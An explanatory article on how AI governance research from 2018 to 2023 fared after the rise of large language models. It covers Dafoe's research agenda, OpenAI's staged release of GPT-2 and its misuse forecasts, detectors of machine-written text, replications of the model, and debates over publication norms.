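# AI governance research overtaken by large language models, 2019–2023

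## What did AI governance research assume before large language models?

AI governance research is the study of how governments, companies and the public decide which artificial intelligence to build and how to use it, and how they could decide better. It became a distinct field around 2018. Between the release of GPT-2 in February 2019 and the end of 2023, language models, which are programs that predict text, went from one of several branches of AI to the main line of development. Much of the earlier research assumed different systems, built by different developers, and a public that paid less attention.

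How much of that work still stands depends on its assumptions. Some proved wrong within months, while others held up better than researchers could have known at the time. A few that looked refuted in 2023 look much sounder in 2026.

### Language models and the systems that came before them

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. The network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. During training, a computer feeds it a passage, compares its prediction for the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual word more probable. Grammar, facts and common patterns of argument all help predict the next word, so the network learns something of each. It can then translate or summarise without separate training for those tasks.

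Scaling means improving a model predictably by increasing its size, its training data and the computation used to train it. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in the training run, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Because chips and electricity cost money, training compute also roughly indicates who can afford to train a model.

In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a program acts in some environment, receives a reward when it does well, and adjusts itself to collect more reward. In *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, an interview published by Wiblin and Harris (2018), Dafoe, a political scientist at the University of Oxford, explained the method through AlphaGo Zero, a program by the AI company DeepMind that learned the board game Go. It played against itself for days or weeks and gradually found strategies that won. AlphaGo Zero is a small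 example of an agent, an AI system that pursues a goal in an environment through many steps of its own choosing. A plain language model is less clearly an agent, since it only continues a text.

Dafoe also pointed out that training a system could take as much as 100 million times the computing power of running it. Anyone with the machines to train a system can therefore run many copies of it. The same asymmetry explains why people argue about open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run because the developer has already done the expensive training.

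OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) described a model that had learned only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, yet could do rudimentary reading comprehension, translation, question answering and summarisation. It had 1.5 billion parameters and had trained on eight million web pages, according to ADTmag's *OpenAI Language Model Update* (2019). OpenAI at first published only a much smaller version because it feared misuse.

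GPT-3 followed in 2020 with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (HISTORY.com, 2025) dates ChatGPT's public release to 30 November 2022 and describes it as the fastest-growing technology product up to then. ChatGPT let people try a language model in a chat window for free. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and OpenAI did not publish its size.

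### A field of about a dozen people

In the spring of 2018, the main research group on long-term AI governance was the Center for the Governance of AI. Dafoe, its director, said in the interview with Wiblin and Harris that it had "almost a dozen" members. It was part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where the philosopher Nick Bostrom had written *Superintelligence* (2014), a book on the dangers of machines far more capable than people. The field had no conference of its own and no single paper to orient newcomers. Dafoe thought the field was about two years behind technical AI safety, which approaches the same dangers through engineering, because computer scientists had seen the problem before social scientists did.

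The dozen included affiliates. Dafoe's *GovAI Annual Report 2018* lists five full-time core researchers, one and a half project management posts, and affiliates from places such as Yale and ETH Zurich. Most of the money came from philanthropy. The Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, awarded the whole institute £13.3 million, and the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with extreme risks, gave $276,000. A joint grant from the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund provided another $250,000.

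The group produced more than ten pieces of research in a year, including a report on malicious uses of AI that over fifty news outlets covered, a study of China's AI strategy, and a survey of machine-learning researchers on when machines would outperform people. That was a respectable output, but a handful of people who read each other's drafts and rely on the same few donors can easily come to share a picture of the future without deciding to.

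Go strongly influenced that view of AI, at least for Dafoe. He told his interviewer that he used to end conversations about AI by reassuring people that there was time, since machines still lost to humans at Go. When DeepMind revealed AlphaGo in 2016, he dropped his plan to wait for tenure before working on the subject and started at once. Since a game-playing program prompted his move, it is not surprising that such programs supplied many of the field's examples.

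### The 2018 agenda

The fullest statement of how the field saw its work is Dafoe's *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (2018), dated 27 August 2018, less than six months before GPT-2. A slide in Dafoe's *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance* (2019) defines governance as the processes by which people make and carry out decisions, from norms to laws. The 2018 agenda is narrower, covering the transition to "advanced AI", meaning systems substantially more capable and dangerous than those of 2018, and it deliberately concentrates on extreme risks.

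Dafoe divides the research into three clusters and compares them to parts of building a city. The technical landscape covers what AI could do, how fast it might improve and how hard it would be to make safe, which Dafoe compares to the price and strength of steel. AI politics includes inequality, surveillance, public opinion, trade and the danger of an international race, and corresponds to the quarrels between developers, residents and businesses. Ideal governance is the master plan, meaning the institutions that people would build if they could cooperate well enough. Dafoe admits that this last cluster is the least developed.

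Dafoe gives a probability of about 10% for the next decade, and about 25% for the next two, that AI might radically transform welfare, wealth or power. According to a footnote, the numbers come from the survey of machine-learning researchers and refer to AI that beats all humans at all tasks. Such AI would surely transform wealth and power, but less capable AI might too, so the survey figures are a lower bound on the probability of the change Dafoe describes. He warns that the respondents had no record of accurate forecasting. The first decade runs until August 2028, and a single outcome is weak evidence of whether 10% was a sensible estimate.

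The agenda's reading list for a general overview consists only of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and a page of policy resources from the Future of Life Institute. It highlights the book's chapters on an intelligence explosion, decisive strategic advantage, worlds with several competing powers, and the overall strategic picture. A newcomer who followed this list in 2018 would have been introduced to the subject through Bostrom's superhuman agents.

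### Checking the agenda against what followed

A premise is a factual assumption about technology, actors or society that a piece of research depends on. *Advanced AI Governance*, a later literature review, uses a closely related term, "strategic parameters", for features of the world that determine which interventions make sense. A premise *failed* if it proved false and *held* if it proved true. It was *early* if researchers were right about an event but wrong about its date. It *returned* if it looked false by 2023 and became true later.

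Researchers' recommendations need to be judged separately from the premises behind them. If a premise turns out to be false, a recommendation based on it is no longer justified unless it has other support, though it may still be good advice. Sometimes a premise holds but the consequence researchers expected does not follow.

Dafoe wrote, "To date AI systems remain narrow", meaning that a trained system solved one problem well and could not generalise as broadly as a person. This was a fair description of AI in August 2018, but it quickly failed as a premise for research about the following decade, because GPT-2 could do several tasks, though badly, without separate training for any of them. The comparison with human breadth is harder to settle, and GPT-2 did not disprove it.

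Dafoe's agenda described two ways AI might develop from the narrow systems of the time. In the first, specialised systems might transform the world long before any machine had common sense. The second rested on a view he attributed to many thinkers, that some core faculty might underlie "few-shot" learning (learning from a handful of examples), and that a machine with this faculty, even at the level of a four-year-old, would rapidly master one domain after another. GPT-3 followed neither path. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced it, showed that it could learn from a few examples. On one test of pronoun resolution, its score rose from 70.2% to 77.7% when it was given some worked examples. But this ability did not lead to general mastery in 2020. GPT-3 was broad but shallow, and the agenda had no category for that combination.

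In the same passage he also claimed that AI would remain highly uneven by human standards, and this claim held for the new systems as well. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), GPT-3 scores 80.5% without examples on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, slightly above the best model trained specially for it. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, it scores 57.6%, compared with 87.2% for the specially trained model.

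Dafoe warned at the start of his technical section that if progress turned out to be sudden and broad, much of the proposed research into the order of arriving capabilities would be wasted. General-purpose models weakened the case for that research, since one model brings many abilities at once, but some of the case remains because those abilities still differ so much in quality.

Dafoe illustrated the limits of 2018 systems with Winograd schemas, which he listed as simple common-sense questions that machines could not answer. In a typical schema, a trophy does not fit into a suitcase because "it" is too large. If "large" is changed to "small", "it" means the suitcase instead of the trophy. People see this easily, while a program that guesses gets half the answers right. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) records that no system did much better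 than guessing at a 2016 competition. The first result above chance, 57.1%, came in 2018, according to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023). Language models then raised the scores. Kocijan reached 72.5% with a pre-trained model in May 2019, and another team had reached 90.1% by November, fifteen months after Dafoe's agenda.

Those systems had extra training on questions of the same kind. Without such training, GPT-3 scored between 88.3% and 89.7% in 2020. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023) reports that, without examples, the best of OpenAI's models scored only 66% and the weakest about 51%, roughly what guessing would produce. The models, the version of the test and the way of scoring all differed, so these figures do not invalidate the earlier ones, but they suggest that success depended heavily on how the experimenters posed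 the question.

So the premise that machines could not answer Winograd schemas failed, but this did not settle whether machines lacked common sense, as the premise was supposed to illustrate. Kocijan and colleagues, who include some of the people who built the test, conclude that solving the schemas is no substitute for common-sense reasoning. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had written to one of them in 2011 that clever engineers would beat the test without addressing the problem of understanding. In an appendix on forecasting, Dafoe himself warns against indicators that someone can "game" by reaching the target while the important event remains far off, but he did not apply the warning to his own example.

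Dafoe's list of ways in which progress might suddenly speed up includes "data overhang". An overhang is a stock of something necessary that goes unused until another ingredient becomes available. His examples are digitised science textbooks, which would become useful once a machine could read them, and the internet more generally. This premise held up more clearly than anything else in the document, since GPT-2 was trained on just such a stock. Dafoe didn't know what method would make the data useful. In the interview a few months earlier, he had imagined a machine that fitted each new book into a great map of knowledge, and hardly anyone would have thought next-word prediction was the same thing. It is more doubtful that the overhang produced the jump in capability he associated with it, because getting from GPT-2 to GPT-4 took four years of successive models.

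On computation, Dafoe cited an estimate by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI that the compute used for leading AI systems had doubled every three and a half months for five years, or grown nearly elevenfold a year. He also cited a finding that the computing power a dollar buys doubled only every three to five years, a gain of perhaps a fifth each year. Nearly all the growth therefore had to come from bigger budgets and longer runs, which together had to grow about ninefold a year. At that pace, a training budget of one million dollars would pass fifty billion in five years. Compute continued to grow, but the two figures together already implied that it could not keep growing that fast for long.

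He then asked a more interesting question, to what extent performance scales with data, compute and training time. It was the right question, and the later history of language models largely answered it. But the agenda lists it with a dozen others, and nothing in the political sections depends on the answer. *Advanced AI Governance* still listed scaling as one of ten possible routes to advanced AI, next to reinforcement learning in rich environments, though scaling had drawn the most sustained attention.

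The clearest mistake about the order in which AI capabilities would arrive concerned personal advisers. Dafoe thought that AI might help citizens take part in politics by informing them cheaply, but set the idea aside because such a system seemed "close to AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and so likely to come late. Four years later, OpenAI (2022) released ChatGPT, a free program that answered follow-up questions and challenged mistaken assumptions. One could argue in Dafoe's defence that good political advice demands far more than the first version could offer, and OpenAI presented that version as a way to learn about the system's weaknesses. But the assumption that advisers would come late was still a poor guide to priorities, because an adviser that millions consult affects politics whether or not its advice is good. Dafoe's agenda gave the subject a single paragraph.

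Learning from human preferences, which helped make such conversation possible, was on Dafoe's list of safety methods. He included it among the techniques for giving machines acceptable goals, and he expected that researchers could test such techniques on near-term systems. VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* describes how OpenAI used reinforcement learning with human feedback to make a related model follow instructions better. Dafoe's expectation held, although the method served to make a product usable as much as to make it safe.

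In the political half of the agenda, Dafoe described basic AI research as open, because scientists wanted recognition, and closed work as mostly the application of known techniques. He added that this might change if AI came to look catastrophically dangerous or strategically valuable. Research did become less open, as he had warned. OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model in February 2019, citing the risk of misuse, and by 2023 it would not disclose GPT-4's size.

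He also counted on a "relatively cooperative relationship" between China and the West, compared with other arms races, as one reason to hope for agreements. Six pages earlier, he had reported Western complaints that China was extracting technology from foreign firms, and had said these complaints were arguably the motive for the Trump administration's trade war. This evidence in the same document made the premise weak, regardless of language models.

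Other conclusions did not depend on the kind of AI system. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, Dafoe named four dangers that he thought could follow from the AI of 2017 with more data, sensors and computing power but no further scientific progress: mass unemployment and inequality, a global market controlled by a few firms, automated surveillance and repression, and sensors good enough to find the submarines on which nuclear deterrence relies. Whether he was right about any of them depends on economies, states and armed forces, and the answer would be much the same if GPT-2 had never existed.

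## What did the staged release of GPT-2 get right and wrong?

OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 because its staff expected people to use machine-written text to deceive others on a large scale. That forecast is unusually easy to check because OpenAI published its reasons on the first day and reported its findings twice before the end of the year. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director at the time, reviewed the episode in 2024.

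### Four releases in nine months

In February 2019, OpenAI named four harmful uses it could imagine for systems like GPT-2: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, mass-producing abusive or faked social media posts, and mass-producing spam and phishing messages. It had little evidence for any of them. Its researchers suggested training the model further on Amazon reviews, a process called fine-tuning, so that a user could request a review with a chosen number of stars. They also admitted that GPT-2 produced reasonable text only about half the time, even on familiar subjects such as Brexit, and that it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

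OpenAI published the small version with the code for generating text from it, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the work anyway. It hoped to limit how many organisations would do so at first, and to give the field time to discuss the consequences. The decision should be judged against that limited aim, since OpenAI never claimed it could prevent everyone else from obtaining the technology.

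Laboratories had held back results before, but OpenAI explicitly cited possible misuse as its reason. It also explained the decision publicly to start a debate about publication norms, the shared expectations about which research, code and models to make public. Miles Brundage, one of Clark's colleagues, described these differences in 80,000 Hours' *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*, a podcast interview recorded on the day of the announcement.

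The staged release itself was a later idea. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI revised its position in May 2019, when it began to publish successively larger versions and to study the effects in between. Early texts give 117 and 345 million parameters for the two smallest versions, but the notes to OpenAI's *gpt-2* code repository explain that those counts were wrong. The corrected sizes are:

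| Release | Parameters | Share of the full model |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | 124 million | 8% |
| May 2019 | 355 million | 23% |
| August 2019 | 774 million | 50% |
| November 2019 | 1.5 billion | 100% |

In May, OpenAI considered how easily each version produced coherent text, how much human work this still took, how soon others would publish something equivalent, and how much legitimate users wanted the model. It judged that many groups could already train a model as good as the 355-million-parameter version, so withholding that one would achieve little.

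OpenAI also began to share the larger versions privately, and by August it had four research partners. Cornell University studied whether people believed the model's text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at what terrorists and extremists could do with the model. The University of Oregon tested it for bias. The University of Texas at Austin examined whether software could still detect the text after someone had fine-tuned the model. OpenAI published its legal agreement for these partnerships so that other laboratories could copy it.

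### What readers believed and what software detected

In August, OpenAI reported on a study in which Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell asked people whether news articles were credible. In one group, 72% found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. To imitate a contemporary disinformation operation, a person had generated the GPT-2 articles and picked which ones to show. The 72% therefore measures GPT-2 together with a human editor, and unselected text would presumably have done worse. Respondents judged only whether an article was credible, so the result doesn't show that the articles changed their minds.

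Cornell then compared the versions of the model. People rated the 355-million version 6.07 on a ten-point credibility scale, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI treated the small final step as a reason to release the full model in November. This was sensible for GPT-2, since more than three quarters of the gain from the 355-million version to the full model had already come with the August release. The reasoning is weaker as a general rule, because a developer that compares each model only with the last one it published could reach a dangerous model through many small steps, none of which looks risky.

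OpenAI also built a detector by fine-tuning RoBERTa, a separate and smaller language model, to tell GPT-2's output from the web pages GPT-2 had trained on. The detector caught about 95% of the full model's text. In August, OpenAI had estimated that a detector in actual use would probably need to be between 99.9% and 99.99% accurate.

Detection accuracy of 95% is too low. Suppose one article in a hundred on a website is machine-written, and the detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds. Among 10,000 articles, it would catch 95 of the 100 machine-written ones but also flag 495 of the 9,900 that people wrote. About five out of six flagged articles would be the work of people. At 99.9% accuracy, it would catch nearly all of the machine-written articles and wrongly flag about ten.

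An adversary could make detection even harder by fine-tuning the model or discarding any text that the detector flagged. OpenAI also found that text from larger models was harder to classify, and expected this trend to continue as models grew. It recommended combining detection software with human judgement, public education and metadata about a text, such as its source.

The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing, and it produced propaganda for each ideology. This showed that extremists could use the model this way, though not that any had. By November, OpenAI had seen people discuss GPT-2's potential for spam and phishing, but had found "no strong evidence of misuse so far". That finding offered limited reassurance, because OpenAI had not yet published the full model and admitted that it could not know of every threat.

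### The objections of 2019

CSET, a security and technology research centre at Georgetown University, reported that first reactions were split. Many machine-learning researchers thought OpenAI wanted hype and media attention, and many thought it was damaging academic openness, since other scientists could not easily replicate or verify the work. People in AI policy mostly welcomed the attempt to develop norms, even if they did not find GPT-2 itself especially risky.

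Clark's account on the day of the announcement partly supports the charge of publicity-seeking. He told 80,000 Hours that OpenAI was acting like a lawn-mower manufacturer that opens its press campaign by announcing that the mower leaks a little oil. Journalists thought the media neglected the dangers of AI, and OpenAI wanted to see whether offering them such a story would improve the discussion. So the company did seek attention for the danger, but its admissions that about half of GPT-2's samples failed and that the model described fires burning under water are some evidence that it did not exaggerate the danger.

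Critics who objected to the lack of openness had identified a real drawback. Only OpenAI and its partners could examine the full model, and the team that later rebuilt it tried several times, without success, to reach GPT-2's developers about technical details.

The strongest criticism of OpenAI concerned its evidence. The Cornell figures, which might have justified the decision, appeared six months after it. In 2024, Clark conceded in issue 375 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, that OpenAI had not done enough experiments to support each misuse on its list. It had studied synthetic news but had run no experiments to support its claim about impersonation.

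Some people disagreed without hostility. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), published on the machine-learning site fast.ai a day after the announcement, made the case for release because its author felt that this side had received little thoughtful input. The essay declined to say whether OpenAI should have released the model, and called for people who knew the history of related fields well to join the analysis. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* responded to a common comparison with Photoshop, which had also made fakery easier. It argued that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

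### The replications

Other developers showed a fair amount of restraint during the staged release, even though the arrangement was voluntary and carried no penalties. By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company NVIDIA had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times the size of OpenAI's. Yet nobody had published a model as large as the full GPT-2. Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, had adopted a similar staged approach, and the start-up AI21 Labs had released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator, to match what was already public.

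Conor Leahy, an independent researcher, nearly ended the staged release early. According to CSET, he announced that he had replicated GPT-2 and would publish his model in defiance of OpenAI's strategy, but changed his mind after discussions with OpenAI and other researchers. His model turned out to be much worse than he had thought. The usual measure is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is guessing among, so lower is better. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, GPT-2 scored 8.63 and Leahy's model 109.47, according to his *Addendum*. He had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI, and blamed the gap on differences in his training setup, which he believed he could easily fix. His difficulties suggest that the details OpenAI withheld did matter, at least for a while.

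Two master's students at Brown University with no previous experience of language models got further. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues published a 1.5-billion-parameter model after OpenAI's August release, and reported in *OpenGPT-2* that its perplexities were similar to GPT-2's on most datasets. The students said that OpenAI's strategy depended on replication being difficult, and that their success showed how many others could do the same. They also regarded large language models as the best available way to counter generated text, and wanted other researchers to build on theirs. But the work was easy partly because others had already published the difficult parts. The students adapted the code of the Grover model, reused most of its settings, and took their text encoding from OpenAI's small models.

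Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence built Grover, a model that writes fake news, to study how to detect it. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* reports that a detector made from Grover distinguished Grover's articles from human ones with 92% accuracy, compared with 73% for the best other detectors. They concluded that defenders need public access to strong generators. Even so, they held back the largest version at first, and Zellers (2019), in *Why We Released Grover*, suggested that reviewers might vote on whether to publish such models.

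OpenAI's detector complicates that argument because it reached about 95% accuracy on GPT-2's text despite being built from a different model. The two tests used different texts, so the percentages are not directly comparable, but OpenAI's result suggests that defenders may need many samples of a model's text more than they need the model. OpenAI had already published large collections of samples in May, including text from the full model. Samples are less useful against an adversary who fine-tunes a model, because defenders need their own copy of the model to find out what the altered versions write.

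The software company Salesforce released CTRL, a model with 1.63 billion parameters, the largest yet made public. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) appealed to openness and replicability as scientific principles, and argued that self-imposed moratoriums had historically been inadequate for governing technologies with so many uses. Still, experts at the Partnership on AI, which was also working on publication norms, reviewed the model before its release. The Salesforce team also tried to anticipate malicious uses and published a code of conduct that had no legal force.

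By November, the model OpenAI was withholding was no longer exceptional. OpenAI acknowledged that others had released larger models since August, and it finished the staged release mainly to give the field a complete example of the process.

In 2024, Clark suspected that OpenAI had provoked the replications by breaking with a norm, which people then wanted to correct. He thought full publication in February would have led to fewer copies. Leahy and the Brown students fit his explanation, since both addressed OpenAI's strategy directly. The other two cases fit less well, because Zellers and colleagues had a purpose of their own and Keskar and colleagues did not present CTRL as a reply to OpenAI. Counting replications is also a poor way to judge the policy. If OpenAI had published GPT-2 in full in February, nobody would have needed to replicate it, but everyone would have had the full model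 at once. Even if the staged release provoked replications that shortened the delay, it still delayed access to a model of that size.

### The forecasts five years later

Clark found that all four misuses on OpenAI's list had happened by 2024, but mostly with much better systems released much later, so the list was early. The effects of these misuses had so far been less significant than he and his colleagues had feared.

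This verdict is generous because the list of misuses gave no dates or quantities. Someone was bound to write a phishing message with a language model eventually. Withholding GPT-2 in particular was justified only if the misuses were also imminent and serious, and according to Clark they were neither.

He offers a persuasive reason for the mistake. OpenAI's staff had asked what an "evil OpenAI" would do with the technology, but few organisations had comparable skill and money. Misuse spread when ordinary people could use the models through simple interfaces such as ChatGPT. Simple interfaces were probably not enough without models that wrote better. In May 2019 a developer named Adam King launched TalktoTransformer.com, where anyone could try the released versions of GPT-2, and OpenAI still found no strong evidence of misuse that November.

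OpenAI missed what Clark considers probably the most disruptive use of language models up to 2024, the production of low-grade content to make money online. The people who do this need not intend any harm. They are paid for attention, and cheap text is profitable even if readers do not find it especially convincing. The Cornell surveys would have been a poor guide to this problem because they measured credibility, and the decisive factor was cost. OpenAI came close to seeing the problem. It said in its announcement that such technologies were reducing the cost of fake content, and Brundage stressed the same day that GPT-2 could write at a superhuman rate and scale. But they applied the point to propagandists and trolls, and overlooked people with ordinary commercial motives.

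Clark's judgement about severity is less well supported than his judgement about timing. He gives no figures for fraud or propaganda, and successful deception is hard to count because victims may never notice it. He was also judging the models of 2024, and influence operations, fraud and persuasion may look worse with the much more capable systems released since. The fear of serious harm could therefore return, even though it was wrong about GPT-2.

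### What nine months could buy

Clark also argues from cost. He cites a public estimate that GPT-2 took about $50,000 to train in 2019, and roughly calculates that the same training would cost $250 in 2024 because computation is cheaper and algorithms are better. By these figures, the price fell by a factor of 200 in five years, halving about every eight months.

Both prices are approximate. Gokaslan and colleagues also put the cost of their replication at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which supports the starting figure, but course slides on *Defending Against Neural Fake News* give only $25,000 for the largest Grover. Starting from $25,000, the price would have halved every nine months. Willison (2024), commenting on Clark's essay, gives the lowest and most recent price, around $20 for a "GPT-2 class" model. That phrase could cover a much smaller model than the full GPT-2, so his figure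 can't safely be added to Clark's series.

At Clark's rate, the cost of training GPT-2 would have fallen from $50,000 to about $23,000 during the nine months of the staged release. Some more research groups could have afforded that, but hardly an ordinary spammer. Someone with $10,000 would have had to wait about a year and a half to train their own GPT-2, and someone with $1,000 between three and a half and four years. Based on price alone, withholding the model could have kept it from poorer users for much longer than nine months.

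This protection would have lasted only as long as every group with a good copy kept it private. Once the Brown students published theirs, a spammer who couldn't afford to train a model could download it. Money was not much of an obstacle for the students, because Google provided the computing power. How long the delay lasted depended far more on when a group was first willing to publish than on the price of training, although falling prices steadily increased the number of groups that might publish.

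The months of delay produced some knowledge but much less protection. Outside researchers could study the full model before the public had it, and OpenAI published its detector with the final release. However, OpenAI reported detection rates in the low to mid-90s percent in August and about 95% in November, which was still far below its own standard for practical use.

Clark concluded that nobody can control a technology whose cost falls more than a hundredfold in five years. This is hard to dispute for GPT-2, but GPT-2 was cheap to train from the start. If a model cost $50 million to train and that cost fell at the same rate, it would take about six and a half years to reach the $50,000 that GPT-2 cost in 2019. A developer that withheld such a model could gain considerably more time, provided that none of its few rivals published an equivalent.

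## Did research on publication norms still matter once laboratories closed?

Because any rival could end a delay like GPT-2's, governance researchers turned from the conduct of one laboratory to the publication norms of the whole field. Their work assumed that AI researchers publish their advances by default, so the way to reduce misuse was to persuade them to publish more carefully.

In *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, the law professor Crootof (2019) described a norm of openness that early leaders of machine learning had created on purpose, so that others could check each advance and build on it. That description was reasonable in 2019, but by 2023 the norm no longer held at the leading laboratories, mostly for commercial reasons that the research had treated as a side issue. Some of the analysis became useful again in 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI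 restricted their strongest models because they feared misuse.

### How disclosure helps attackers and defenders

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether publishing dangerous research leads to more misuse or less. The same paper can help a criminal and the people trying to stop him. They took the idea of an offence-defence balance from the study of war, where it means the relative ease of attacking and defending, and applied it to a piece of knowledge. They left out the other benefits of publication, such as economic growth and scientific progress, so a laboratory could accept their analysis and still decide to publish research that favours attackers.

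Attackers gain little from a publication if they would have obtained the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or hearing of it from other attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe call this factor counterfactual possession. Attackers must also be able to use the published knowledge, which depends on whether they follow the research, how much money and skill they need to apply it, and whether they can adapt defensive knowledge, as when they learn from a detector's design how to evade it.

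The people who gain most from published research are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe place these people in a "Goldilocks zone" of capability. Who they are depends on what the researchers release. Trained parameters help people who cannot afford to train a model, and code helps people with modest skills. A new scientific idea mostly helps strong teams that were already close to finding it.

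Researchers often defend publication by saying another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately exclude this argument and want researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to make. This is good advice for a community that shares a norm, since otherwise everyone can use everyone else as an excuse. It is less helpful to a laboratory whose rivals reject the norm, because withholding something a competitor publishes the following week prevents very little.

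Defenders, too, may already have the knowledge. Facebook employed many AI researchers and would probably have discovered most of what it needed to protect its platform on its own. Publishing a warning achieves nothing if the danger is already obvious. Disclosure helps defenders most when it draws more people into looking for a solution, and when an effective solution exists and can spread easily.

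Publishing the details of a software flaw tends to favour defence once a patch is ready. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker, who can often write a patch within weeks and send it to users over the internet. Attackers might well have found the flaw themselves, because finding flaws is normally easier than making scientific discoveries.

Both sides in the GPT-2 dispute borrowed from computer security. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from that field. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, at first criticised OpenAI for withholding a model he considered harmless. When his own team published CTRL, he accepted that such models were dangerous but argued that the danger was a reason for openness, as in security research. One of the Brown students who replicated GPT-2 pointed out that security researchers often delay publication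 by only about a month.

Shevlane and Dafoe thought the comparison with software security was misleading, since flaws in other fields cannot be patched as easily. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to give up the master-key system. Publishing knowledge of uranium enrichment is worse still, because a centrifuge blueprint does not help anyone build better defences against a nuclear attack.

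They argued that AI often exploits social habits, which, like locks, are harder to update than software. In one case, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and no company can issue an update that stops people recognising each other by voice. Software that detects artificial voices might help, but someone would have to monitor ordinary calls, and false alarms and evasion would be as much of a problem as they are in detecting GPT-2's text.

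Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would increase misuse on balance in a "significant fraction" of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They supported this with well-chosen examples rather than a count of cases, so it is hard to test. Their list of factors has lasted better because researchers can apply it to systems that did not exist in 2020.

### A software flaw, a text generator and a model that finds flaws

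The table applies the main factors to three cases. Shevlane and Dafoe discussed the first two, while the third became pressing only in 2026.

| | One software flaw | A text generator such as GPT-2 | A model skilled at finding flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get it anyway? | Often | Some states would, most spammers would not | Few could train one, but someone else might publish one |
| How much skill does misuse take? | Little, once attack code exists | Little, given the trained model and a simple interface | Little, if the model also writes the attack |
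| Is there a fix? | Usually a patch | No reliable one | A patch for most flaws, but very many flaws at once |
| How does the fix spread? | Software updates | Changes in what millions of people trust | Software updates, if maintainers can keep up |
| What does this favour? | Publishing after the patch | Caution, if the harm is serious | Letting defenders use the model first |

The third case combines features of the other two. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Attackers may have known of such flaws, but it would be rash to assume they would soon have found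 them all without such a model.

However, software maintainers can usually patch these flaws once someone reports them. Comparisons with software security were misleading for GPT-2, but they suit this model well. Giving the model to defenders first resembles the old practice of telling the manufacturer about a flaw before telling the public, except that defenders receive a tool for finding flaws instead of a single report.

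Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that Anthropic's partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws in their own systems between April and July 2026. Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software by October, and more than 33,000 of the flaws were critical or highly severe. The article does not give the number repaired, which matters because a flaw that defenders know about but have not fixed is still open to any attacker who finds it independently. The defenders' head start therefore helps only to the extent that they complete patches during it.

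### Asking researchers to consider the consequences

Shevlane and Dafoe explained what to weigh before publishing research, but not who should weigh it. Crootof listed ten considerations, including who might be harmed, how badly, how soon and how permanently, whether victims would learn of the harm, and what society would lose if the research stayed private. She thought research teams, their institutions, independent boards and governments might each be suited to judging different harms. Peer review, grant conditions, tax incentives and legal liability could give researchers a reason to take part.

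The Partnership on AI, whose members include companies and charities, made six recommendations in *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), all concerning people who write, supervise or review papers. It asked researchers to report more about the possible consequences of their work and to make such discussion normal. Research leaders were to review consequences early and commend staff who identified harmful ones. Conferences and journals were to consider consequences in peer review and set up a separate process for risky papers.

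NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, had already tried something similar in 2020, when it required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, including possible harms. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos read a sample of 300 statements for *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021). The statements covered bias, privacy, jobs and the environment, but varied greatly in how specific they were and how much uncertainty they expressed.

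In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist that covered societal impact alongside matters such as reproducibility. Ashurst and colleagues collected all the 2020 statements for *AI Ethics Statements* and concluded that such a requirement needs better incentives, clearer guidance and more open discussion of what counts as a good answer. A checklist helps with guidance because its questions are specific. It does much less for incentives, because an author can tick a box with even less thought than it takes to write a paragraph.

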